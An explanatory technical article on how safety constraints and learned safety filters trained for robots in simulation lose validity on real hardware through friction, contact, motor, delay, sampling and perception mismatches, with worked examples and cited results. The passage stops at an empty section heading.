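# Loss of safety constraints and safety critics when robots move from simulation to hardware

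## What is a safety constraint learned in simulation, and what is moved to the robot?

A safety constraint is a condition that a robot must meet while it works, such as staying upright, staying clear of people and furniture, holding on to an object, or pressing no harder than a given force. Many robots now learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome and adjusts itself to score higher. Most of this training happens in a simulator, software that computes how the robot's body and surroundings would move. Engineers often build the safety constraint in the simulator too, then copy the result to the physical robot. The real motors, joints and floor do not respond exactly as the simulator computed, so the robot can lose its ability to meet the constraint even if it can still do its task.

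### Why robots learn in simulation

Robots are trained in simulation partly because training on hardware takes time and causes wear. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, according to the review chapter *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). On hardware, that would take months of continuous running, with a person standing by to set the robot back on its feet. Simulators on graphics processors run thousands of robots in parallel and faster than real time, and nearly all current research on legged walking starts in simulation.

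For safety, the more important reason to train in simulation is that failures there do no physical damage. A learning program finds out which states lead to a fall largely by falling. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simulated agent can learn from unsafe interactions that would be catastrophic in reality. The simulator can also produce, on demand, the rare shove or slip that a real robot might meet once a month. But if nearly every fall in the training data is simulated, the robot's learned predictions of danger are only as good as the simulator's modeling of foot slip and motor delay.

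The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real robot respond to the same action in the same state. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, write the part of it that concerns motion as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions lie. A matching term covers perception, that is, the difference between simulated and real sensor readings. Since the formula takes an average over the situations the real robot meets, a simulator can match ordinary walking closely, be badly wrong during the half-second of a slip, and still score a small gap. The slip is where a constraint on falling matters.

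Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected score in simulation and on hardware. A policy that tolerates the differences can transfer well even from an imperfect simulator. But a policy may also score highly in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and according to the survey, transferring such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

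### A budget for cost

A state is a set of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings well enough to predict what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds and the position of a held object. An action is a command, such as the sixteen joint targets that a controller sends to a robot hand twenty times a second. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns the state into an action. Real robots rarely have access to the full state, so software must estimate the rest from sensor readings, called observations.

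The standard way to add safety to this picture is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Besides a reward $r$ for doing the task, the designer defines a cost $c$ for unsafe events, for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$. The training algorithm then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

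The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later events count for less. Because the format states safety as a separate constraint, the designer does not have to guess how many points a collision should subtract from the reward for reaching a goal.

However, the condition limits only an expected total, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail in some runs. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it falls, which ends the run, and the budget is 0.01. If every fall came at the first step, one run in a hundred could end in a fall. Discounting allows more falls if they come later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and twenty steps a second, a fall ten seconds into the run counts as only 0.13, so seven runs in a hundred could end that way and the policy would still be within budget.

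The expectation also averages over starting states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) observed that a CMDP does not determine which states are safe to start from, and that averaging over them can leave particular states unsafe. It proposed a training method to deal with this. Suppose a robot starts 95 of every 100 runs on a flat floor, where it never falls, and the other five on a staircase, where it always falls. Its average is no more than 0.05 falls per run, so it satisfies a budget of 0.05.

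Unlike a limit on an average, "never fall" applies to every state the robot visits, so safe behavior in other states does not make up for a breach. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. The paper expresses such a rule as a limit on every transition the policy produces, $c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w$. Most of the conditions people want robots to meet, such as no collisions and no dropped objects, have this form, but many training methods handle the averaged form. A policy can therefore meet its budget in simulation and still not be safe in the sense its owner intended.

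### Four forms of a transferred constraint

**A policy trained under a cost limit** is moved to the robot as network weights only, without the cost function, the budget $d$ or the simulator. At run time the policy maps sensor readings to actions, and no part of the robot's software computes a cost or compares it with $d$. The constraint exists only as a tendency in the policy's behavior. If friction on the real floor has changed that tendency, the robot gives no warning before it falls.

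**A safety critic with a threshold.** A safety critic is a learned function that scores how likely, or how close, a failure is. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version in which the critic $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ estimates the probability that the robot will later fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the safety-constrained policy. The policy may not choose any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Training takes place in a setting where failures do no harm, such as a simulator.

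A safety critic's score always depends on what the robot would do next. In simulation, *SAC-Loco* (2025) put a four-legged robot into dangerous states, ran a dedicated safe policy from each, and labelled the state by whether that policy could recover. On the real robot, the critic's output, between 0 and 1, is compared with a threshold to decide when to hand over from the ordinary policy to the safe one. Using the critic on hardware therefore assumes both that the state is as dangerous as it looks and that the recovery will work as it did in simulation.

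Neither claim comes with a proof. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate danger, but still reports failures with the threshold set to zero. It attributes them mainly to the network's approximation error early in training, and notes that bounding the probability of failure limits the number of failures without eliminating them.

**A control barrier function.** A control barrier function (CBF) is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set and negative outside it, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

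$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\alpha h$$

with $\alpha$ a positive constant. (The general definition, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give it in their tutorial, allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.) Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may drop quickly. At the edge $h=0$, so it may not drop at all, and the robot cannot cross.

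Suppose a slow wheeled robot must stay 0.2 m from a wall, and its action is its speed $v$ towards the wall. Let $h$ be the distance minus 0.2 m. Then $dh/dt=-v$, and with $\alpha=2$ per second the condition becomes a speed limit of 2 m/s at a distance of 1.2 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m, and zero at 0.2 m. A heavy robot that cannot change speed instantly needs an $h$ that includes its speed as well as its position. Finding a valid $h$ is hard for complicated machines, so researchers often fit a neural network to represent it.

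Computers act in steps, so in practice the condition takes a discrete form,

$$h(s_{k+1})\ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_k),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1$$

which follows from the continuous one with $\eta = 1-e^{-\alpha\Delta t}$ for a step of length $\Delta t$. At $\alpha=2$ per second and twenty steps a second, $h$ may lose at most about 9.5 per cent of its value per step. To check this before acting, the robot has to predict $s_{k+1}$, and for that it needs a model of its own motion, $s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k)$. The model travels with the barrier function.

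**A reachability safe set.** *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) distinguishes the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains all states that are not failures. The safe set, which is usually smaller, contains the states from which the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely. In the paper's example, a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is outside the safe set, even though it has not hit anything and is still in the constraint set.

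Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set. The designer picks a margin function $\ell(s)$, negative in failure states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The method then assigns to each state the value

$$V(s)=\max_{\text{actions}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

which is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. In the robust version, a disturbance within an assumed bound works against the robot at every step. The safe set is the set where $V(s)\ge 0$. Wang and colleagues computed it for a simulated car on a race track, with a state of five numbers, and the set draws in from the track edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. No valid CBF can enclose a larger safe set than this one, and many enclose a smaller one.

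According to Hsu and colleagues, the exact computation on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. For a robot as complex as a humanoid, a neural network has to approximate $V$. The network that defines the safe set is then in effect another safety critic, but it outputs a margin, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues' critic outputs a probability. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) reports hardware runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid for which policy training, data collection and the learning of the safety value all took place in simulation. Only the evaluation of the learned function happened on the robot, and even that required changes, because some simulated observations were not available on the hardware, such as signals of contact between the robot's links and an obstacle.

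The four forms differ in what they freeze in advance and in how much they leave for the robot to check.

| Form | Fitted or fixed beforehand | Read or estimated at run time | Warning available on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy under a cost limit | Policy weights | The policy's usual observations | None |
| Safety critic | Critic weights, threshold $\varepsilon$ | State or observations, often with the proposed action | Estimated chance of failure |
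| Control barrier function | $h$, $\alpha$, motion model $f$ | State and proposed action | $h$ and its predicted change |
| Reachability safe set | $V$ as a grid or network, fallback policy, disturbance bound | State, often with the proposed action | Margin to failure |

### How a safety filter uses them

A critic, barrier function or safe set produces numbers, and a safety filter uses them to decide when to intervene. The filter sits between the task policy, which pursues the goal, and the motors, and checks each proposed action. Hsu and colleagues describe three parts that all safety filters share: a monitor that tests the action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a scheme for changing the action when the test fails.

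The simplest scheme is a switch. With a reachability value function it reads

$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if } V\big(f(s,\pi_{\text{task}}(s))\big)\ge 0\\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The task policy controls the robot until its next action would take the robot out of the safe set, and then the fallback takes over. By induction, if the robot starts inside the safe set, where the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter only allows actions that preserve that ability, the fallback will always be available. This filter interferes as little as possible, but if the task policy keeps driving the robot toward the boundary of the safe set, control can switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback, which makes the motion jerky.

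CBF filters instead make the smallest change that satisfies the condition:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\;\|a'-\pi_{\text{task}}(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}(s,a')\ge-\alpha h(s)$$

For many robots, the action affects the motion linearly, so the problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step. If the wheeled robot is 0.3 m from its wall and the commanded approach speed is 1 m/s, the correction lowers the speed to 0.2 m/s and the robot keeps moving. Critics can be used either way. *SAC-Loco* switches, while other methods that Zhao and colleagues review sample new actions from the policy until one scores below the threshold, or adjust the proposed action by gradient descent on the critic until it does.

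Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, offer a complete example on a real machine. Their task policy moves an object to commanded positions and orientations within a sixteen-joint robot hand, with the wrist at any angle. The constraint is not to drop it, written as the margin

$$\ell(s)=0.3\text{ m}-\|p_{\text{object}}-p_{\text{hand}}\|$$

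so the object counts as dropped once it is more than 0.3 m from the base of the hand. (The paper calls the region $\ell\ge 0$ the safe set. In Hsu and colleagues' terms it is the constraint set, since an object already slipping from the fingertips is still inside it.) The filter is a network that adds a correction to the task policy's action, with a weight that the operator can turn up or down. Chuang and colleagues trained policy and filter in simulation and ran both on the hand zero-shot, that is, with no further training. With a motion-capture system tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached went from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. The drop counts are small, but they come from a long trial by the standards of the field, 13.3 hours and 4,800 goals over all conditions, and they show that a filter fitted entirely in simulation can do useful work on hardware.

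### What every transferred constraint assumes

All four forms depend on the same three assumptions: the real dynamics match the simulated ones, the robot knows its state, and the limit is right for the hardware.

A CBF or a reachability filter depends on the dynamics explicitly, through the model $f$, while a critic or a policy depends on them implicitly, through the simulated experience used to train it. A constraint that held in simulation can fail if the real robot slides further or brakes later. As and colleagues show that the expected cost on hardware can exceed the simulated cost by an amount that grows with the mismatch, so a policy can stay within the limit $d$ in training and exceed it on the robot. Engineers can allow for some error by training across many simulated versions of the robot (domain randomization) or by computing the safe set against a worst-case disturbance. Both methods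 still assume that the real error lies within the range the engineers chose. Learned functions also require training to have covered the conditions the robot will meet. *Physical AI* (2026) calls the failure of this a distribution gap, and adds that any gap grows in closed loop, since each wrong response changes the state from which the next action starts.

A simulator supplies the exact state, so it is easy to overlook how much a safety constraint depends on it. Hsu and colleagues note that most of the safe-control literature assumes perfect state information, as does much of their own review. Even a good barrier function gives the wrong speed limit if it is evaluated at the wrong distance. Results from the robot hand suggest a similar effect. When Chuang and colleagues replaced motion capture with a single depth camera on the wrist, drops without the filter rose from 16 to 88. The filter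 reduced them to 46, a cut of about half, compared with three quarters with motion capture. The camera version also used a different policy and a retrained filter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of less accurate state information, but the result is in the expected direction.

The limit itself gets the least attention. Someone chose the cost function, margin or threshold to represent a real harm, and that choice may fit the simulator better than the robot. *Physical AI* describes an equivalent problem with task success, where a simulated test counts a part as successful because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point from industrial practice, where safety specifications are valid only within an operational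 design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate safely. The 0.3 m margin suits a hand held in free space, with every goal within about 0.2 m of its base. If there were a table 25 cm below the hand, a wineglass could slip out and break on it without crossing the limit.

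## How do friction, contact, motors and delay break a constraint that held in simulation?

A simulated robot can differ from the real one in its grip on the floor, its contacts, its motors and its timing, and each difference spoils a different part of a safety constraint. A robot that has to stop in front of a wall shows where they come in, because its barrier function fits on one line:

$$h = D-\frac{v^2}{2a}\;\ge\;0$$

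$D$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the available deceleration. The second term is the braking distance, so $h$ is the room the robot would have left if it braked as hard as it could now. Suppose the simulator gives $a=4$ m/s². At 2 m/s, the robot then needs 0.5 m to stop. If the real floor allows only 2 m/s², it needs 1.0 m. If the brakes also respond 0.1 s late, it travels another 0.2 m before it starts to slow, for a total of 1.2 m. At 0.6 m from the wall, the simulated deceleration still gives $h=+0.1$ m, so a safety filter does not intervene, although the robot needs twice the distance it has.

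A filter that starts braking when $h$ reaches zero does so 0.5 m from the wall. How hard the robot then hits depends on which number was wrong:

| What differs from the simulator | Distance needed from 2 m/s | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 m | 0 |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 0.7 m | 1.3 m/s |
| Braking at 2 m/s² instead of 4 | 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Both | 1.2 m | 1.7 m/s |

### Friction on the floor

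On level ground, friction limits deceleration to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Braking at 4 m/s² requires a $\mu$ of at least 0.41, and with half that friction the robot can brake at only about 2 m/s². If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, $a$, the part of the constraint that describes what the robot's actions can achieve, may therefore be too high. In a general CBF, the same error appears in the predicted $dh/dt$. The filter finds an action that satisfies the condition in the model, but the feet slide and $h$ falls faster than the condition allows. A reachability safe set is too large for the same reason.

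Lin, Peng and Bansal tested this on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (December 2024). The robot had to cross a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half the trials, an oil-soaked tarp lay directly in front of the first obstacle. They compared two shields. One, from *Agile But Safe* (ABS; He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), hands control to a recovery policy when a learned value function indicates danger. The other, their own adaptive filter, estimates the model's error from the robot's recent motion and becomes more cautious as the error grows. They also ran each controller without a shield. The naive planner in the table heads straight for the goal without trying to avoid obstacles.

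| Controller | Shield | Collisions in 10 trials, normal floor | Collisions in 10 trials, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS running policy | None | 1 | 9 |
| ABS running policy | ABS | 1 | 8 |
| ABS running policy | Adaptive | 0 | 1 |
| Sampling planner, learned gait | None | 5 | 9 |
| Sampling planner, learned gait | Adaptive | 1 | 2 |
| Naive planner, learned gait | None | 10 | 10 |
| Naive planner, learned gait | Adaptive | 0 | 2 |
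| Sampling planner, Unitree's gait | None | 5 | 10 |
| Sampling planner, Unitree's gait | Adaptive | 0 | 1 |
| Naive planner, Unitree's gait | None | 10 | 10 |
| Naive planner, Unitree's gait | Adaptive | 0 | 3 |

The ABS shield made no visible difference here. On the normal floor the robot collided once with or without it, and on the tarp it collided eight times with the shield and nine without. According to Lin and colleagues, the robot drifted on the oil and the shield intervened too late, as in the braking example. One collision against eight is unlikely to be luck, even with ten trials each (Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx 0.005$). Even with the adaptive filter, collisions over all five controllers rose from 1 in 50 on the normal floor to 9 in 50 on the tarp. Lin and colleagues attribute the filter's remaining failures partly to disturbances larger than it had estimated, and partly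 to the unavoidable lag before a change of floor shows up in the estimate.

Lin and colleagues' result calls for some caution because they tested a competitor's shield, ABS, on their own course. In He and colleagues' own trials, ABS succeeded 9 or 10 times out of 10 on each of three courses. The robot also ran on icy snow, but they give no count for those runs. The two sets of results are compatible, because He and colleagues trained ABS on friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.1, and the friction of an oiled tarp is probably below that range.

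The two shields differ in more than their handling of friction, so the hardware trials alone do not show that the online estimate made the difference. Lin and colleagues also compared the filter with and without the estimate in simulation. With the ABS running policy and varied friction and payload, there were 9 collisions in 100 trials with the full adaptive filter, 35 with the filter but no estimate, and 25 with no filter. With two other controllers, using the filter without the estimate led to somewhat fewer collisions than using no filter, or about as many. A safe set computed for the wrong friction can therefore do very little to prevent collisions.

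### Contact with objects

The lower the friction at the fingertips, the harder a hand has to squeeze to hold an object. Two fingers that pinch a 0.5 kg object from the sides must each press with at least $mg/(2\mu)$, which is 3.1 N at a simulated $\mu=0.8$ and 6.1 N at a real $\mu=0.4$. If the object breaks at 5 N, the simulated hand can satisfy both "do not drop" and "do not crush", but no policy can satisfy both on the real hand with this grip.

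Fingers must also make and break contact at the right moment. A small error in position decides whether a finger touches the object or misses it, so it can cause a sudden, large error in the predicted next state. *ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation for a five-fingered hand and ran them on the real one. The policies sensed joint positions but not touch, and training had already varied the object's properties and the motor gains. Asked to flip a box or a phone within the hand and end in a stable grasp, the hand succeeded in 7 of 50 trials. A mistimed release could leave the object misaligned during the flip. In a second task, turning a screwdriver, fingers landed in the wrong place or pressed too lightly.

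The fault was local enough that a person could correct it by guiding only the thumb while the simulation-trained policy moved the other fingers. For the box, this took 2.4 minutes of guidance over 30 recorded runs and mostly meant retracting the thumb slightly to let the object turn. Li and colleagues then trained a new policy on these recordings, with fingertip forces among its inputs, and it succeeded in 43 of 50 trials. They did not measure how much of the original failure came from fingertip friction and how much from contact position or timing. The original policy's 43 failures in 50 trials include stalled flips as well as drops, so they do not give a drop rate.

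When the limit is a force, contact stiffness falsifies the quantity under the limit. An arm of effective mass $m$ that meets a surface of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$ turns its kinetic energy into compression, so the peak force is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

A 2 kg mass that hits a simulated surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m at 0.1 m/s produces a peak force of 14 N. If the real surface is four times as stiff, the peak is 28 N. A policy that kept to a 20 N limit throughout training would exceed it on first contact with the same motion.

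Force limits sometimes still hold on hardware. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes policies that push a peg into a hole on a real Franka arm, a common research robot. A trial counted as a break if the estimated force passed 20 N. The training had included extra variation in dynamics and noise. The only break, in 1 of 100 trials, came from a policy that commanded only positions. It kept tapping the surface as it searched for the hole, and its average force was also higher. Policies that also controlled force kept steady contact while they lined up the peg. One break is too few to rank the methods, but the tapping fits the formula, since each new contact is another impact.

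In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot handed small objects to people under a barrier-function shield, and the contact force stayed below 10 N in the real trials. The paper still lists joint friction, actuator latency and contact modelling as sources of small deviations. The shield also reduced accuracy somewhat, because it suppressed corrective movements close to the target.

A simulator can also remove a hazard. In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues trained a humanoid care robot, AIREC, to lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, and carried out the transfer with a 15 kg mannequin. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place. Some policies learned to press hard against it to help set the patient down, which would have tipped the real chair over. If an empty 15 kg chair has its centre of mass 0.25 m from the edge it pivots on, a push of about 74 N applied half a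 metre above the floor will tip it, unless it slides first.

No cost limit could have caught this in training, because the simulated chair was fixed in place and the cost for tipping it would have been zero for every policy. Miller and colleagues corrected the fault by inflating the chair's collision shape in the simulator, which kept the robot's body off the real chair. They could have made the simulated chair movable instead, but then the policy's behavior would have depended on how accurately they modeled the chair's mass, brakes and wheel friction. The inflated shape avoids that dependence, but it also rules out harmless contact.

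### Motors that do not follow the formula

Many simulators replace the motor and its electronics with an ideal spring and damper:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{cmd}}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

The policy commands a joint angle $q_{\text{cmd}}$, and the joint receives a torque $\tau$ that pulls it from its current angle $q$ towards the command, minus some damping. Real motors have friction, limited torque and their own control loops, so an action does not produce the same force as in simulation. A filter can therefore approve one action and the motors carry out another. If the constraint is a torque limit, the simulated margin is wrong even when the joints follow the right path.

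AIREC's real arms run under an impedance controller whose exact equation Miller and colleagues did not know. When they compared one transfer with its simulation, the real joint positions followed the commands with a small lag, but the torques differed substantially from the simulated ones. The mismatch grew with joint speed, so they replayed the simulated motion at 10 commands a second instead of 30. The robot also stops itself when a torque or a position error passes its rated limit. It stopped often while lowering the mannequin into the chair, when several joints were near their limits, and the team could not eliminate these stops.

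Another limit carried over to hardware better because Miller and colleagues had copied it into the simulator. AIREC makes an emergency stop if its zero-moment point, the point on the floor where the ground's support effectively acts, leaves a 12 by 12 cm square. The team ended any simulated run in which the point left this square, applied a large penalty, and gave the policy the point's position as an input.

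Even so, the same replayed motion sometimes worked and sometimes failed. The AIREC paper reports no success rate, and the robot was following a recording, so the policy could not correct errors. The results are therefore good evidence of how the mismatches arise, but not of how often a live policy would have violated its limits.

Differences between simulated and real motors can make a legged robot fall. When He and colleagues trained their running policy without random torque perturbations, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running, which they attribute to these differences. The perturbations are added to the joints during training and reach about 7 N·m at the hardest level. A policy trained with them cannot depend on each joint delivering exactly what it commands. He and colleagues show the head strike in photographs but don't report how often it happened.

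The ABS running policy peaked at 4.0 m/s in simulation and 3.1 m/s on the robot, a loss of 22 per cent. An earlier policy, retrained for the comparison, dropped from 4.1 to 2.5 m/s, a loss of 39 per cent. The earlier policy also called for more torque in simulation, with a peak of 35.5 N·m against 23.5 for the ABS policy. Two policies are weak evidence, but this difference would be expected if real motors fall short of simulated ones mainly near their limits. Emergency braking also pushes motors near their limits, so a robot that matches its simulator at a walk may not match it in an emergency stop.

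### Delay

A command always acts on a later state than the one it was computed for. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts the time for sensing, state estimation, running the policy, communication and the motors' response as part of this delay. It also explains that many simulators pause the physics until the policy returns an action, so a slow network adds no simulated time, whereas a real robot keeps moving while its computer works.

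Delay makes the filter check the constraint at the wrong state. It evaluates $h(s_t)$, but the action takes effect at $s_{t+\tau}$, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.1 m for every 50 ms of delay. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) gives typical delays of milliseconds for robotic systems and a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles. Robots that run large neural networks now also have delays of a few tenths of a second.

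The usual correction for delay is to predict where the robot will be when the command arrives, using the commands already sent, and to evaluate $h$ there. Molnar and colleagues proved that this keeps a robot safe, with an allowance for prediction error, and demonstrated it on a simulated Segway. But *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that the prediction needs accurate values for both the delay and the dynamics. If the filter assumes a delay of 0.1 s and the true delay is 0.15 s, the robot moving at 2 m/s is 0.1 m closer to the wall than predicted. Errors in modeling friction and the motors also make the prediction less accurate.

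A delay inside a force or position loop does damage of another kind. A spring-like controller pulls back with a force $-kx$, where $x$ is the distance from the target. If the force arrives $\tau$ late, it is roughly

$$-k\,x(t-\tau)\approx -k\,x(t)+k\tau\,\dot x(t)$$

and the last term pushes in the direction of motion. A stiffness of 1,000 N/m with a 50 ms delay removes 50 N·s/m of damping. If the loop had less than that to begin with, it oscillates with growing swings, and an arm in that state will break limits on force and clearance alike.

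*GenerativeMPC* (2026) reports that gains that were stable in simulation became unstable on a two-armed mobile robot. In simulation, the controller and the physics shared one 50 Hz loop, but on the robot, a data bus added a delay of 30 to 60 ms. The team retuned the impedance settings for hardware. One arm gain went from 12.0 in simulation to a proposed 1.5, while a gain for the wheeled base rose from 5 to 25, so the gains could not all be scaled down by a single factor.

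Delay causes less error if the training includes it. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) trained a remotely operated arm with random delays and tested it under delays of 90 to 290 ms. The mean position error was 3.7 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on the real arm, with no retraining. The extra 0.8 cm is modest for a task policy but could still break a safety constraint, because a clearance of 4 cm would cover the average error in simulation but not on the hardware.

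The largest count of safety violations under delay comes from simulation. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) reports 4,000 episodes with $\pi_{0.5}$, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A violation meant that the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 N. A 400 ms delay raised violations from 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of episodes with the camera in its usual place, and from 21.5 to 58.5 per cent with the camera turned by 60 degrees. In one episode, the robot did the task safely with either the delay or the turned camera alone, but with both it swept across the table, knocked a bowl 19 cm aside and pressed on the table with 201 N.

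The effect also occurs at delays well below 400 ms. At 60 degrees, a 200 ms delay raised the violation rate by 16.5 points more than the two changes would have done separately, and the network takes 221 ms to compute its next movements on an ordinary consumer graphics card. Liu and Thapa Magar leave tests on real robots to future work.

### The gap between control steps

The constraint is meant to hold at all times, but even with no delay, the robot's computer checks it only at intervals. At 20 checks a second, a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.1 m between checks. If $h$ is 0.01 m at one check, a filter that uses only the current value of $h$ does nothing, and at the next check $h$ is $-0.09$ m. Filters that predict the next state avoid this failure, but they can still miss a violation between checks, such as when the robot clips the corner of a table while moving between two positions that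 are both clear of it.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that meeting the CBF condition at the sampled instants is not enough for safety, and derive what has to be added. In the notation used here, one of their conditions is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h + L\,\Delta\,T$$

where $T$ is the time between checks, $\Delta$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and $L$ measures how strongly the terms of the condition vary with the state. The extra term covers the worst that can happen before the next check, and it grows in proportion to $T$. The paper also gives a less cautious version, based on how fast $dh/dt$ itself can change, whose extra term is at most half as large. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) similarly adds a small buffer to a condition on $h$ at successive checks, and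 proves safety in between.

This mismatch is the easiest to handle in theory because the engineer usually knows $T$. The proofs still assume that the motion model, which supplies $\Delta$ and $L$, is correct and that the checks run on schedule. When a busy computer skips a check, $T$ doubles for that step, and so does the extra term the robot needs.

### Several mismatches at once

Real robots have all of these errors at once, so testing one at a time can miss the danger. Suppose the braking robot is 1.1 m from the wall when it has to stop. It needs 1.0 m with poor friction alone and 0.7 m with the delay alone, so it passes both tests. With both errors, it needs 1.2 m and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Liu and Thapa Magar explain that each error uses up part of a safety margin, but harm begins only when the margin is gone. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous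 Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) describes the same pattern in racing cars, where controllers that do well in simulation often get worse abruptly on the real car as errors in the dynamics, late state estimates and slow execution act on each other.

This also makes violation rates harder to predict than task success. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies on a simulated and a real Franka arm, in tasks such as taking an object from a crowded table without toppling anything. It tested twelve matched combinations of policy, task and condition, each with 30 runs in simulation and 30 on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates.

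That figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones. In the paper's larger simulated benchmark, the policies never broke a rule in the crowded-table tasks. If that was also true here, simulated violations did not vary in half of the comparison, so no correlation could appear there. The kinds of accident did carry over. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in the simulator and on the real arm. But a policy's violation rate in simulation was almost no help in predicting how often it would knock things over in reality.

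## What happens to a constraint when the robot misjudges its own state or surroundings?

A safety filter works with an estimate $\hat s$ of the robot's state, which software computes from cameras, joint encoders and other sensors. The filter evaluates $h(\hat s)$, but safety depends on $h(s)$, where $s$ is the true state. The filter can therefore approve an unsafe action even if $h$ is correct and the friction, motors and timing all match the simulator. The robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it is 0.4 m from the wall but its camera puts the wall at 0.6 m, the filter computes $h=+0.1$ m and does not intervene. The true value is $-0.1$ m, so the robot can no longer stop before the wall.

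### Noise, bias, drift, late readings and missed objects

Noise changes from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. The mean of 25 independent readings is five times as accurate as a single one. Engineers add random noise to the simulated sensors during training, and a policy with access to recent readings can learn to rely on several of them. A filter that checks only the current estimate does not benefit from this averaging. If the robot is at the edge of the safe set and the noise is symmetric, a switching filter accepts the next unsafe action about half the time.

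A bias is an error that stays the same, such as the offset from a camera mounted two degrees out of alignment. Averaging measurements does not remove it. Training can still account for it if the simulator draws an offset at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout, so that the policy learns to leave a margin. In the robot-hand study, Chuang and colleagues redrew an error of up to 3 mm per axis in the object's position at every step, and gave each joint encoder an offset of up to 0.03 radians that lasted for a whole training episode.

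Drift is an offset that grows over time. It can occur, for instance, when a robot tracks its position by adding up its own movements. Training episodes are often too short to show it. If an estimate drifts by 1 mm per second, the error reaches only 2 cm in a 20-second episode but 60 cm after ten minutes of work.

A late measurement has the same effect as a late command. The filter checks an earlier state, and the error grows with the robot's speed. Chuang and colleagues measured a 62 ms lag in their camera and its software, and trained with lags of up to 100 ms. Training with random delays can account for such a lag if the real delay falls within the range used in training.

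Failing to detect an obstacle does the most damage, because the obstacle is then absent from the estimated state and $D$ becomes the distance to whatever lies behind it. Noise of a few centimetres never produces an error like that. A simulator can delete objects from the sensor readings at random, but no policy can steer around something that no sensor detects, so at best it learns to go slower everywhere.

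### A margin for estimation error

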